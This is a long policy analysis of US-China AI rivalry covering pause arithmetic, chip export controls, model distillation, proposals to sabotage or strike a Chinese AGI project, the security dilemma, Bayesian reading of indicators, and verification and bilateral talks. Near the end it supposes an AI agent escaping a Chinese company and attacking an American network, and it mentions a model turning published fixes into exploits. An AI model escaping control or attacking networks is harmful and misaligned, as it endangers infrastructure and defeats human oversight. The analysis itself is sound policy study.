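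A pause that both countries observed would avoid the problem, but each would need to check that the other was complying. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control could provide those checks. Civilian and military AI are often the same software, so inspectors would need extensive access to each country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example by running them on different hardware. That would help verify limits on weapons, but it wouldn't show whether a civilian laboratory had stopped training a larger model.

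People who refuse to slow down also assume that China is close enough, and determined enough, to take advantage of any delay. If it isn't, the United States would give up months of testing to protect a lead that was not in danger.

### Restricting chips and model copying

American restrictions on AI chips also grew out of the fear of a race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to autumn 2022, when Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, gave a speech linking advanced computing to national security. The Biden administration spent the next two years cutting Chinese companies off from the best chips and the means to make them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that officials turned to chips as a chokepoint because they believed the United States had to stop China from reaching AGI first.

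According to Chan, as of April 2026 the United States strongly restricted technology sales to organisations linked to the PLA, controlled exports of its most advanced chips to all of China, and tried to keep China from getting the machines that make them. Washington had loosened the chip controls for Nvidia's H200. In early September, before Xi's visit to Washington, CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) listed major decisions still to be made about how far, "or whether", to restrict chips and chipmaking technology, and about how to regulate Chinese open models.

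Chip controls can be defended without assuming that China is racing to build AGI. If China does want AGI, having fewer chips will slow it down. If it wants AI for its factories instead, the controls cost American companies some sales but still keep American models ahead. The controls also make it safer for American developers to slow down, because the further behind China is, the longer they can pause without losing their lead.

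Chan accepts that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term, but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 Chinese chips had 41 per cent, and Huawei expected to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. Each Huawei chip still performs well below Nvidia's, so Huawei links hundreds of them into a single system, which uses more electricity.

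Chip controls that cut China's supply of computing power now but make it grow faster would eventually leave China with more. As an invented example, suppose that without controls China would obtain 100 units this year, rising by 20 per cent a year. With controls it obtains only 50, but its own industry grows faster and the supply rises by 50 per cent a year. China would then have less computing power for about three years and more after that. The claim that controls are sound whatever China intends is therefore safest for the next few years. A planner who fears a short race to AGI should favour controls more than one who expects a contest lasting decades.

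The best reply to Chan is that Beijing would have wanted its own chip industry even without the controls. By his own account, China founded one of its two largest chipmakers in the 1990s and the other in 2000, and in 2014 it set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. Beijing also limited imports of the H200 when it had the chance to buy more. Lifting the controls now would probably bring more foreign chips into China for a while without persuading it to stop developing its own.

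Controls on chipmaking machines look easier to defend than controls on chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported in 2024 that domestic makers supplied only about 1 per cent of China's lithography tools, which print circuits onto silicon. A laboratory in Shenzhen has since built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography tool, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. Until then, Chinese factories have to make advanced chips with older machines and throw many of the chips away.

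Chinese companies can get around both kinds of control. They can rent restricted chips in other countries without importing them, and in 2024 the Commission found that Washington had no general power to stop this. An executive at an Australian company that rented out Nvidia chips to Chinese customers explained, "There is demand. There is profit." The controls also do little to reduce the danger that most concerns the Navy, because the PLA needs comparatively few chips.

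Copying is a simpler problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large campaigns to distil their models through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them, and the three companies have begun sharing information to stop them. Blocking these campaigns would lower *r* in the pause calculation and would have little downside, since companies want to catch fraudulent accounts anyway. It wouldn't stop Chinese progress, for the reasons Chan gives, and it can't affect models that American companies choose to publish. But even a planner who was quite sure that China wasn't racing would have no reason to let Chinese companies copy American models for free.

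### Intervening to stop a Chinese project

In its August 2026 report on AGI, CNAS recommended that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommended preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China got it first. Jacob Stokes, the author, assumed for the sake of argument that AGI was near, without predicting that it was, and asked what governments would then have to decide.

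TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* makes the report sound more like a call for war than it is. Stokes listed missile strikes among the options to consider, including strikes before China had finished developing AGI, but he described them as the choice with "the most escalation risk". He thought sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", a prediction nobody can test safely. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, said striking data centres over how China might one day use them would be the height of recklessness. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, in the state-run Global Times, dismissed the idea as a fantasy.

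Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their argument that each great power would fear for its survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in every field that matters strategically. Each would therefore use cyberattacks, or even strikes on computing and power facilities, to prevent it. Knowing this, neither side should try to build such a system alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believed it already existed.

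If they are right, the threat also applies to the United States. The Commission's Manhattan Project would be the kind of one-sided bid for dominance that they expect a rival to sabotage. A president who adopted both policies would start a project that, under his own theory of deterrence, China should attack.

Nuclear deterrence also had advantages that this arrangement lacks. Each superpower could count most of the other's missiles, and nobody would have mistaken a nuclear attack for an accident. A government watching a foreign data centre can't easily tell how close its developers are to superintelligence, and the developers may not know either. When a training run fails, they may be unable to tell whether sabotage or a bug caused it.

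Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. He considers three ways to prevent a frightened rival from attacking: making an attack likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. Secrecy makes them harder to combine. Hiding a laboratory protects it from attack but also frightens the government looking for it. A threat to retaliate is weak against covert sabotage because the victim may not be able to prove who did it.

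The quality of the intelligence therefore matters more here than in any other decision. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that China has a secret project close to AGI, and that American agencies would detect such a project 90 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time if there were none. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, so an alarm would be correct only 0.045 ÷ 0.140, or about 32 per cent, of the time. If an American president attacked on every alarm, about two attacks in three would be against a project that did not exist. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, the agencies would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to about half of 1 per cent.

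The United States could also undo a mistaken decision to race, slow down or restrict chips more easily than a mistaken strike on China. Congress can cancel a programme, developers can resume training, and officials can grant an export licence. After a strike, Beijing would decide whether the war stopped there. The United States invaded Iraq over weapons that searchers never found, and China, unlike Iraq, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

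The best argument for intervention is that waiting could be a mistake if China were about to gain a decisive advantage. But CNAS itself gives a reason to doubt that the advantage would come so quickly. Stokes argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable. If the process took years, the United States would have time to copy the technology, and followers have so far caught up using far fewer chips than leaders needed. Preparing to steal Chinese AGI is therefore a much better precaution than preparing to bomb it. Spying is also risky, but governments constantly spy on each other without going to war.

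An exercise is still worthwhile. In RAND's *Two Moonshots* games, players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials would do better to discover such disagreements in a game than in a crisis. The organisers should make the intelligence wrong in some of the games, without telling the players which, and should treat a decision not to intervene as a possible success. Otherwise officials could come away from an exercise on how to stop China believing that they are expected to do so.

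### How the decisions fit together

| Decision | What it assumes about China | If the assumption is wrong | Best objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed race | It is racing, or could start unseen | Wasted money, rushed testing and perhaps a race that nobody else had begun | The evidence of a state race is thin | Waiting for proof could leave too little time |
| One-sided pause | It will stay behind, or depends on American work | The United States loses its lead | China would not stop | A short pause or a slower pace uses only part of the lead |
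| Chip controls | It can't soon replace what it can't buy | China has a stronger chip industry sooner | Controls push China to make its own chips | Beijing wanted to do so anyway |
| Blocking model copying | Its developers gain from copying | Little harm | Chinese developers also invent their own methods | Partial protection is still cheap |
| Intervention | It is close to AGI and would gain a decisive advantage | Possible war with a nuclear power over a project that did not exist | Intelligence can't be certain enough | Waiting could be worse if the danger is real |

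Some of these policies complement each other. If chip controls and barriers to copying lengthened China's lag from seven months to nine and cut *r* from 1 to 0.75, American developers could pause for up to 12 months without losing their lead, rather than seven. Officials who want a slower pace therefore have good reason to support the controls, even though many of the original supporters wanted to win a race.

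However, chip controls may eventually make intervention more dangerous. CNAS wants the government to track what goes into building AGI, and chips are among the easiest things to track while China buys them from American companies. Once Chinese developers rely on Huawei, American analysts will have to estimate output from factories they can't visit. Their warnings would become less reliable, and a president considering intervention might have to decide whether to believe one.

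## Allowing for China's response to American plans

American chip controls have given Chinese developers another reason to buy from Huawei, and other American measures can also change what China does. A planner who ignores these effects may help create the danger the plan is meant to address.

The political scientist John Herz gave the security dilemma its name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live without a common authority fear attack, so each acquires power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst, which alarms the first group again. This cycle can start even if no group wants war.

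*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the usual definition of a security dilemma, which is that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. But before the First World War, a British navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

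The dilemma is milder for states that can survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor showed itself, but Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and could not. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. People who disagree about a race to AGI often disagree about whether a country could survive a rival's lead.

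### Attack, defence and AI

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on two conditions. One is whether attack has the advantage over defence, both in how much a dollar spent on each achieves and in whether it is better to strike first. The other is whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
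|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell them apart | Severe: even states that only want safety arm and act like aggressors | Milder: rivals can often be safe at the same time |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed, usually after some warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

If Chinese and American officers both come to believe that AI rewards whoever strikes first, a crisis could become as dangerous as if they were right. European leaders before 1914 thought attackers had the advantage, so they hurried to mobilise, although trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

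Hacking comes closest to the severe case. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks showed that a model can turn a published fix into an attack before users install it. A hacker who knows of a secret flaw also has a reason to use it before someone repairs it. Outsiders can't easily tell defensive work from offensive work, because both begin with a search for flaws. The advantage may not last, because a software company can run the best model on its own code before anyone else sees it.

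Drones are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Jervis considered short-range weapons more useful for defence, because they can't reach far into enemy territory. But he also pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without covering its troops with anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Chinese coastal drones could both protect the mainland and keep American ships away while the PLA invaded Taiwan.

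Outsiders would have great trouble telling whether a government building AGI wanted it for protection or conquest. Nuclear weapons make this uncertainty less frightening. Jervis treated secure nuclear forces as equivalent to a defensive advantage, because an attacker would suffer destruction in return. If Fearon is right that even AGI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, each government can safely react slowly to news about the other's AI.

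Some precautions largely avoid the dilemma. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest Five-Year Plan, the cybersecurity analyst Mei Danowski notes that it is the first of these plans to call for disaster recovery and backup systems. Neither country has much to fear from the other's backups. But a strong defence can free a state to attack elsewhere. Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that once his country had fortified its western border, the states of central Europe would see that France could no longer enter Germany, and would change their policies.

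### Treating the threat as fixed

Garthoff found that Cold War estimators took Soviet intentions and forces as "given", something they might misjudge but that American policy did not change. With rare exceptions, they did not consider that Moscow might be reacting to American forces, or that their own estimates, by shaping those forces, could affect the threat they were estimating. He blamed this partly on a habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive. The agencies could not plainly acknowledge that Soviet leaders had defensive aims until the late 1950s and early 1960s, and the habit returned when Soviet missile forces grew in the late 1970s.

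In the case of the missile gap, US intelligence agencies may have missed the Soviet response to America's own buildup. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, then began the huge expansion that the agencies failed to predict. The Soviets may have been reacting to the American buildup, but the timing doesn't prove it, since Soviet leaders may have wanted to match the United States all along.

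Jervis explains that leaders who know their own weapons are defensive tend to assume that the rival knows it too. If the rival objects or arms, they take this as proof that it was planning an attack. When senators discussed the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation contemplating aggression had cause to fear it, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them.

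Mistaking an aggressive state for an insecure one can be worse than the reverse. British leaders in the 1930s believed that fear and misunderstanding had caused the First World War, so they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances.

### The sprint and the hedge when China reacts

The earlier choice between a sprint and a hedge assumed that the probability that China is racing, *p*, is the same whatever Washington does. If *p* is 0.6, the expected loss is 30 + 10 × 0.6 = 36 for the sprint and 10 + 45 × 0.6 = 37 for the hedge, so the planner narrowly prefers the sprint.

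Now suppose that *p* is 0.6 only because the United States sprints, and would be 0.3 if it hedged. The expected loss from sprinting is still 36, but the expected loss from hedging is 10 + 45 × 0.3 = 23.5. Sprinting is then worse by 12.5 points, and the planner would probably never discover the mistake.

After the sprint begins, there is a 60 per cent chance that analysts will find China racing. If they do, a planner who thought *p* was fixed at 0.6 would feel confirmed. But someone who thought China was reacting to American plans would also have predicted a 60 per cent chance, so the finding can't favour either view. The two views differ only on what China would have done if Washington had hedged, which nobody can now observe. If China is reacting, and would race against a sprint whenever it would race against a hedge, then half the probability of a race comes from the sprint itself. The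 planner could therefore draw the wrong lesson from completely accurate reports.

Even a small reaction can change the decision. If *p* is 0.6 under a sprint, the hedge is better if it brings *p* below 26 ÷ 45, or about 0.58. The sprint is better if China is very likely to race under either plan. With *p* at 0.9 under a sprint and 0.8 under a hedge, the expected loss is 39 for the sprint and 46 for the hedge.

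A sprint might also discourage China. If a sprint convinced Beijing that China could not win, and *p* fell to 0.2 while a hedge left it at 0.6, the expected loss would be 32 for the sprint and 37 for the hedge. Discouragement seems less likely than provocation, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips, so Beijing has little reason to give up. But a planner should estimate *p* separately for each option instead of assuming that a sprint would either provoke or discourage China.

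Planners can also leave out the option that would calm both sides. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the option of neither country building one.

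### What Chinese officials say they are answering

Chinese officials and state media describe China's military growth as a reaction. Within two weeks of the Pentagon's latest China report, the state magazine Beijing Review published *The season for speculation* (Liang, 2026), an opinion article that called the growth an "unavoidable response" to American pressure. The article also repeated the Foreign Ministry's charge that Washington exaggerates the threat to justify modernising its own nuclear weapons.

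The article is weak evidence of what drove the build-up, because China gave up nothing by publishing it and it responds to a report about forces that already existed. Liang also says that China is modernising its forces so that nobody can coerce it over unification with Taiwan, an aim that Beijing would have even if the Pentagon published nothing. The Defence Ministry had responded similarly to an earlier Pentagon report, calling the findings false and accusing the United States of harming China's security, according to TRT World's *US is world's 'biggest disruptor' of peace*.

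China has made similar complaints about military AI. In TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin responds to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. He says China opposes using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", and warns that giving algorithms power over life and death could end in loss of control. In its 2019 defence white paper, more than six years before Hegseth's memorandum, China had already made the broader accusation that the United States was pursuing absolute military superiority through new technology.

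China's leaders also plan for the worst case. Xi often urges officials to practise "bottom-line thinking", which means preparing for the worst outcome while working for the best. In May 2023 he told the party's National Security Commission to prepare for worst-case and extreme scenarios. If officials in Beijing follow this advice when they read Hegseth's order to act "as if we were at war", they will assume he means it. Washington may then treat their precautions as evidence for its own worst-case assumptions about China.

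Each government's plans already contain language that the other could read as threatening. In the DigiChina collection, the economist Martin Chorzempa compares the Five-Year Plan with Trump's AI Action Plan. The stated goal of the American plan is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", while the Chinese plan uses military language about storming fortified positions.

The push for home-made chips is better evidence of a reaction, because it costs money and affects what companies buy. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society says Beijing drafted its previous Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, before Washington's broad chip controls. The new plan is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, sees the controls as a reason for Beijing's plans to share computing power across the country and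 send work to underused data centres. Charles Sun of Yale says the finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half.

### Would China have done it anyway?

The rival explanation is that Beijing wants a strong army, control of Taiwan and its own chip industry for domestic reasons, and would pursue these goals whatever Washington did. The dates give this explanation some support.

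| Chinese statement or policy | American move it supposedly answers | Earlier Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's call to prepare for extreme scenarios, May 2023 | Chip controls, October 2022 | Xi urged "bottom-line thinking" in January 2019 |
| Liang's article, January 2026 | Pentagon's China report, December 2025 | The Defence Ministry gave a similar reply in autumn 2023 |
| Jiang's warning about military AI, by March 2026 | Hegseth's memorandum, January 2026, and the reported demands on AI companies | The defence white paper made a similar charge in July 2019 |
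| Five-Year Plan's push for chip self-reliance, March 2026 | Chip controls, October 2022 onwards | Beijing set out in 2014 to lead the chip industry by 2030 |

In every row, China already held a similar position before the American move, so that move can't have created the Chinese policy from nothing. This doesn't show that China's policies are independent of American ones, because the earlier positions may have been responses to earlier American moves. The 2019 white paper, for instance, came two years after the Pentagon started Project Maven.

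A change that follows an American move may also have another cause. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan and six in the last one, but ChatGPT and the chip controls both came between the two plans. Beijing would surely have written more about AI even without the controls. The plan to share computing power has a domestic cause too, since local governments had wasted money on data centres that few people used.

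Planners can learn more from how China responds when Washington relaxes a measure. Beijing's limits on H200 imports are some evidence that it is acting for domestic reasons, although fear of another American cut-off could also explain them.

If China's reactions continue after the American actions that caused them have ended, a planner can't safely try a sprint first and switch to a hedge later. Suppose *p* stayed at 0.5 after Washington abandoned a sprint. Hedging at that point would cost 10 + 45 × 0.5 = 32.5, compared with 23.5 if Washington had hedged from the start.

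The most plausible reading of the chip evidence is that Beijing wanted its own industry anyway and the controls made it hurry. There is much less evidence about AGI, because Washington has not begun a state-run sprint and nobody has seen how Beijing would respond to one. A planner should treat the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 as a possibility to take seriously, though no measurement supports it yet.

### Does it help to know where the rival stands?

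Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the American atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Better information would presumably have made that race less urgent, but Emery-Xu and colleagues show that it can also make a race more dangerous.

In their model, two states compete to build a risky technology. State *i* has a research capability *x*ᵢ and chooses a level of safety *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *k*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ. Its chance of beating state *j* is

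e^(*mk*ᵢ) ÷ (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)),

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is zero, the outcome is a coin toss, and when it is very large, the slightest lead in performance wins. The winner then uses the technology safely with probability *s*ᵢ. Otherwise a disaster strikes both states and leaves them with nothing. After a safe outcome, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η stands for the enmity between them.

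If both states know each other's capability and the race is perfectly decisive, a leader with an advantage of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. A leader only 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. A leader that is 0.9 or more ahead can choose complete safety.

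Publishing the gap can therefore let states relax if they are far apart, but it leads them to cut corners if they are close. In one set of simulations, publicity was more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* was above about 6, at which point a state with a performance lead of 0.45 wins about 94 per cent of the time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly suggests that a confident leader may be more inclined to race if it knows exactly what building superintelligence requires.

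CAISI's published measurements of the Chinese lag are probably reassuring if a follower can still overtake the leader through luck and copying, but they could be harmful if both governments believe that a lead of a few months will be decisive. The model can't be used to tell whether a seven-month gap is close, because nobody knows how to convert months into its units.

Reducing enmity can help as much as extending the lead. If enmity, η, falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a leader that is 0.45 ahead raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of disaster drops from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. In practice, reducing enmity would mean convincing Beijing and Washington that losing the race would not put either country at the other's mercy.

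The historical cases in the same study are less persuasive than the mathematics. The study uses the missile race as its example of a hidden gap that led to danger, because the US Air Force wrongly believed it was far behind. But the danger in the model is an accident caused by unsafe technology, whereas the example is mainly about how many missiles each side built.

Other work suggests that the state in second place deserves as much attention as the leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a game choose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fall behind take more risks, though governments may behave differently. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a mathematical model, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In related work, Emery-Xu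 and colleagues find that when hostility is high, a larger gap increases the risk. An American lead might therefore make China more reckless if it is very hostile, but more careful if it is less hostile.

Secrecy also makes agreements harder to keep. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to slow down and can see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company that cheats build a larger lead before its rivals respond, which makes cheating more tempting. The paper is about companies, but unreleased AI systems in China and the United States would give both governments the same temptation.

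## Testing the assumptions and revising the plan

If neither government can see the other's unreleased AI, American planners could keep assuming the worst long after the evidence contradicts that assumption, or keep hedging after China has started to race. They can guard against both mistakes by writing down in advance what evidence would change the plan and when they will look for it.

Planners can't simply wait for AGI to appear. CNAS divides the contest into phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it, but warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe a clear moment when AGI arrives. It wants Washington to track what goes into building AGI and to set performance thresholds for frontier models.

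### Indicators to fix in advance

An indicator should be specific enough that two officials who disagree about China would still agree on whether it had appeared. For example, 100,000 advanced chips working for one state programme that trains frontier models would be a better indicator than "more state computing", which is too vague because China's Five-Year Plan already calls for sharing computing power across the country. At the speed assumed in the earlier calculations, 100,000 chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under five months.

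| Indicator | How easily outsiders could see it | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 advanced chips under one state programme | Buildings and power lines are easy to see, but their purpose is not | Shared computing for industry |
| Officials order leading developers to stop publishing models and papers | The silence is obvious, but the order may be secret | Companies want to charge for their best models |
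| The PLA orders a frontier model for a whole command, beyond a trial | Easy in public tenders, very hard in classified ones | Office work and logistics |
| Beijing drops its limits on H200 imports and orders jump | Easy, because Washington licenses the sales | Chinese chipmakers fall short |
| Beijing accepts limits on training, with foreign inspectors (evidence against a race) | Very easy, because Americans would take part | A secret site elsewhere |

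A PLA order would be better evidence of whether Chinese forces plan to use AI in a war than of whether the state is racing to AGI.

Early evidence on the H200 indicator comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China. He said on 20 November that China had ordered few of the chips while it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On its own this is modest evidence against a race, because Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in foreign data centres instead. But four days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted that kind of remote access, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. If the new rule works and Chinese companies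 still order few H200s, that will strengthen the case that Beijing is in no hurry. A jump in orders would be evidence of a race, though companies might only be replacing the chips they used to rent.

### How far evidence should move the estimate

Suppose a planner starts with a probability of 0.3 that China is racing. Before analysts look for the 100,000-chip programme, she estimates that they would find it 60 per cent of the time if China is racing and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, China is racing in 300, and analysts find the programme in 180 of those. They also find it in 70 of the other 700. If analysts find the programme, the probability that China is racing therefore rises to 180 out of 250, or 0.72.

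The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is

P(racing | evidence) = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*),

where *p* is the starting probability, *a* is the chance of seeing the evidence if China is racing, and *b* is the chance of seeing it if China is not.

Suppose a Chinese leader promises restraint. The planner expects such a promise in 80 per cent of racing worlds and 90 per cent of the others, because it is useful to both kinds of government. The promise appears in 240 racing worlds and 630 others, so the probability of racing falls only from 0.30 to 240 ÷ 870, or about 0.28. Planners are therefore right to pay little attention to such speeches, but they should notice if the speeches stop. Silence would occur in 60 racing worlds and 70 others, which would raise the probability to 0.46.

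Failing to find the chip programme is also evidence. Analysts would find nothing in 120 racing worlds and 630 others, so the probability of racing should fall to 0.16. The size of the fall depends on how well analysts can search. If China could hide the programme so well that analysts would find it in only 20 per cent of racing worlds, finding nothing would leave the probability at 0.28, the same as after the promise of restraint.

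With the losses used earlier, a planner should switch from a hedge to a sprint when the probability exceeds about 0.57, so the discovery would change the decision. If the planner also gave the sprint a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threshold would rise to about 0.84, and the discovery would not change the decision.

The percentages are guesses, and writing them down shows where people disagree. A colleague who expects China to build a huge state programme for its factories anyway might put the chance of analysts finding one at 50 per cent even without a race. The discovery would then raise his probability of a race only from 0.3 to 0.34. If the two of them learn that they disagree before the evidence arrives, they can look for an indicator that would persuade both.

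Analysts also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Treating ten promises of restraint as separate pieces of evidence would lower the probability from 0.3 to about 0.12. But a government that had decided to hide a race would readily repeat the promise, so the last nine add almost no information. The same problem arises with alarming evidence. A large state programme would probably impose secrecy on its laboratories, so an analyst who has already found the programme should not be much more alarmed by the secrecy.

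### What games can test

Officials can also test a plan by playing through a simulated crisis. RAND's crisis games on AGI revealed that players held different assumptions about how much time was left, a difference that a written plan could easily hide. Other assumptions remain largely untested. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, widen or prolong a war. He told VOA, "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price" (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

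A game can't reveal what the Chinese government intends. Suppose the team playing China chooses to race in eight games out of ten. The players are acting on their own ideas about China, so they would have made the same choices whether or not the real government was racing. So *a* and *b* are equal in the formula, and the probability stays at 0.3. Chinese scholars and retired officials could correct some American misconceptions if they played, but they probably don't know the leadership's secret plans. Serving officials might know more but would have good reason to hide it.

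Games can still measure how well Americans read the evidence. The organisers could secretly tell the China team to race in half the games and to spread AI through its economy in the other half, then ask the American team each time which one it faced. If the Americans said "racing" in nine out of ten games where China was racing, but also in seven out of ten where it wasn't, their verdict would raise a 0.3 probability that China is racing only to about 0.36. A real intelligence team might do better, with more time and better sources, but that result would give officials reason to be wary of their own conclusion that China is racing.

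The organisers could also run the same crisis with and without the plan's worst-case assumption. If the players' advice barely changes, officials can stop arguing about the assumption and turn to a more important one.

### What inspectors could check

China could give the strongest evidence that it is not racing for advanced AI by accepting inspections, provided that inspectors could detect cheating. Inspectors can check nuclear technology without seeing much else, because it has visible facilities and few civilian uses. AI has so many civilian uses that inspectors would have to see much more, and Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control.

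The physical parts are the easiest to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and read its electricity meters, and could then work out the largest model its owner could have trained. Suppose the two countries agreed to train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about 289 days to break the limit, and one with 100,000 chips would need about 29. Inspectors would therefore worry most about very large sites, which are also the hardest to hide. They would need meters that recorded continuously, because a visit every six months could miss a 29-day training run entirely.

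A limit like this can quickly become outdated. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4, whose training would have broken the limit, even though Kimi's training took only about one-seventeenth of the permitted operations. The negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved, or add tests of what the finished models can do.

Nobody could reliably check where a model's weights had gone. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Military software is just as hard to check. An inspector might see a drone that waits for an officer's approval before it fires, but the PLA or the US military could change that setting the next day.

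Vaynman and Volpe's plan to make military systems recognisable, for example with watermarks, depends on an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices, to avoid losing access to large markets, or to get state help with compliance costs. These incentives would probably be weaker for the PLA's suppliers, since their main customer is domestic and might not want its systems to be recognisable.

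### What the talks with China have produced

The two governments have agreed on little that anyone could verify. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed before the May 2026 summit. The promise was easy to make, because few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war, and checking it would mean opening either country's most secret command systems to inspection. A government racing to develop advanced AI would have made the same promise as a cautious one. It may still be useful, since officers in both countries can cite it against anyone who proposes automating a launch.

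After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI, Bessent said the two countries would write a "protocol" on how to proceed, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Both governments fear such groups, so they could cooperate on this even during a race. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested discussing American chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That might well work, but a planner would learn less from AI talks that left out chips.

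Chinese and US officials held a first dialogue on AI in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit that month, the two governments agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Although China's commerce ministry counted the September dialogue as the first, the US administration described the November talks as the inaugural round, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

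The incident channel could be useful whatever China's intentions are. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and attacked an American network, officers in Washington might mistake it for an act of war, and a quick call could stop them from retaliating. The channel could also provide evidence. A government that promptly reported an accident in its own laboratories would reveal a weakness and perhaps a secret project, so an honest report from Beijing would be far more informative than its agreement to set up the channel. The channel was apparently not ready in early November, when Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it. In the same speech, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

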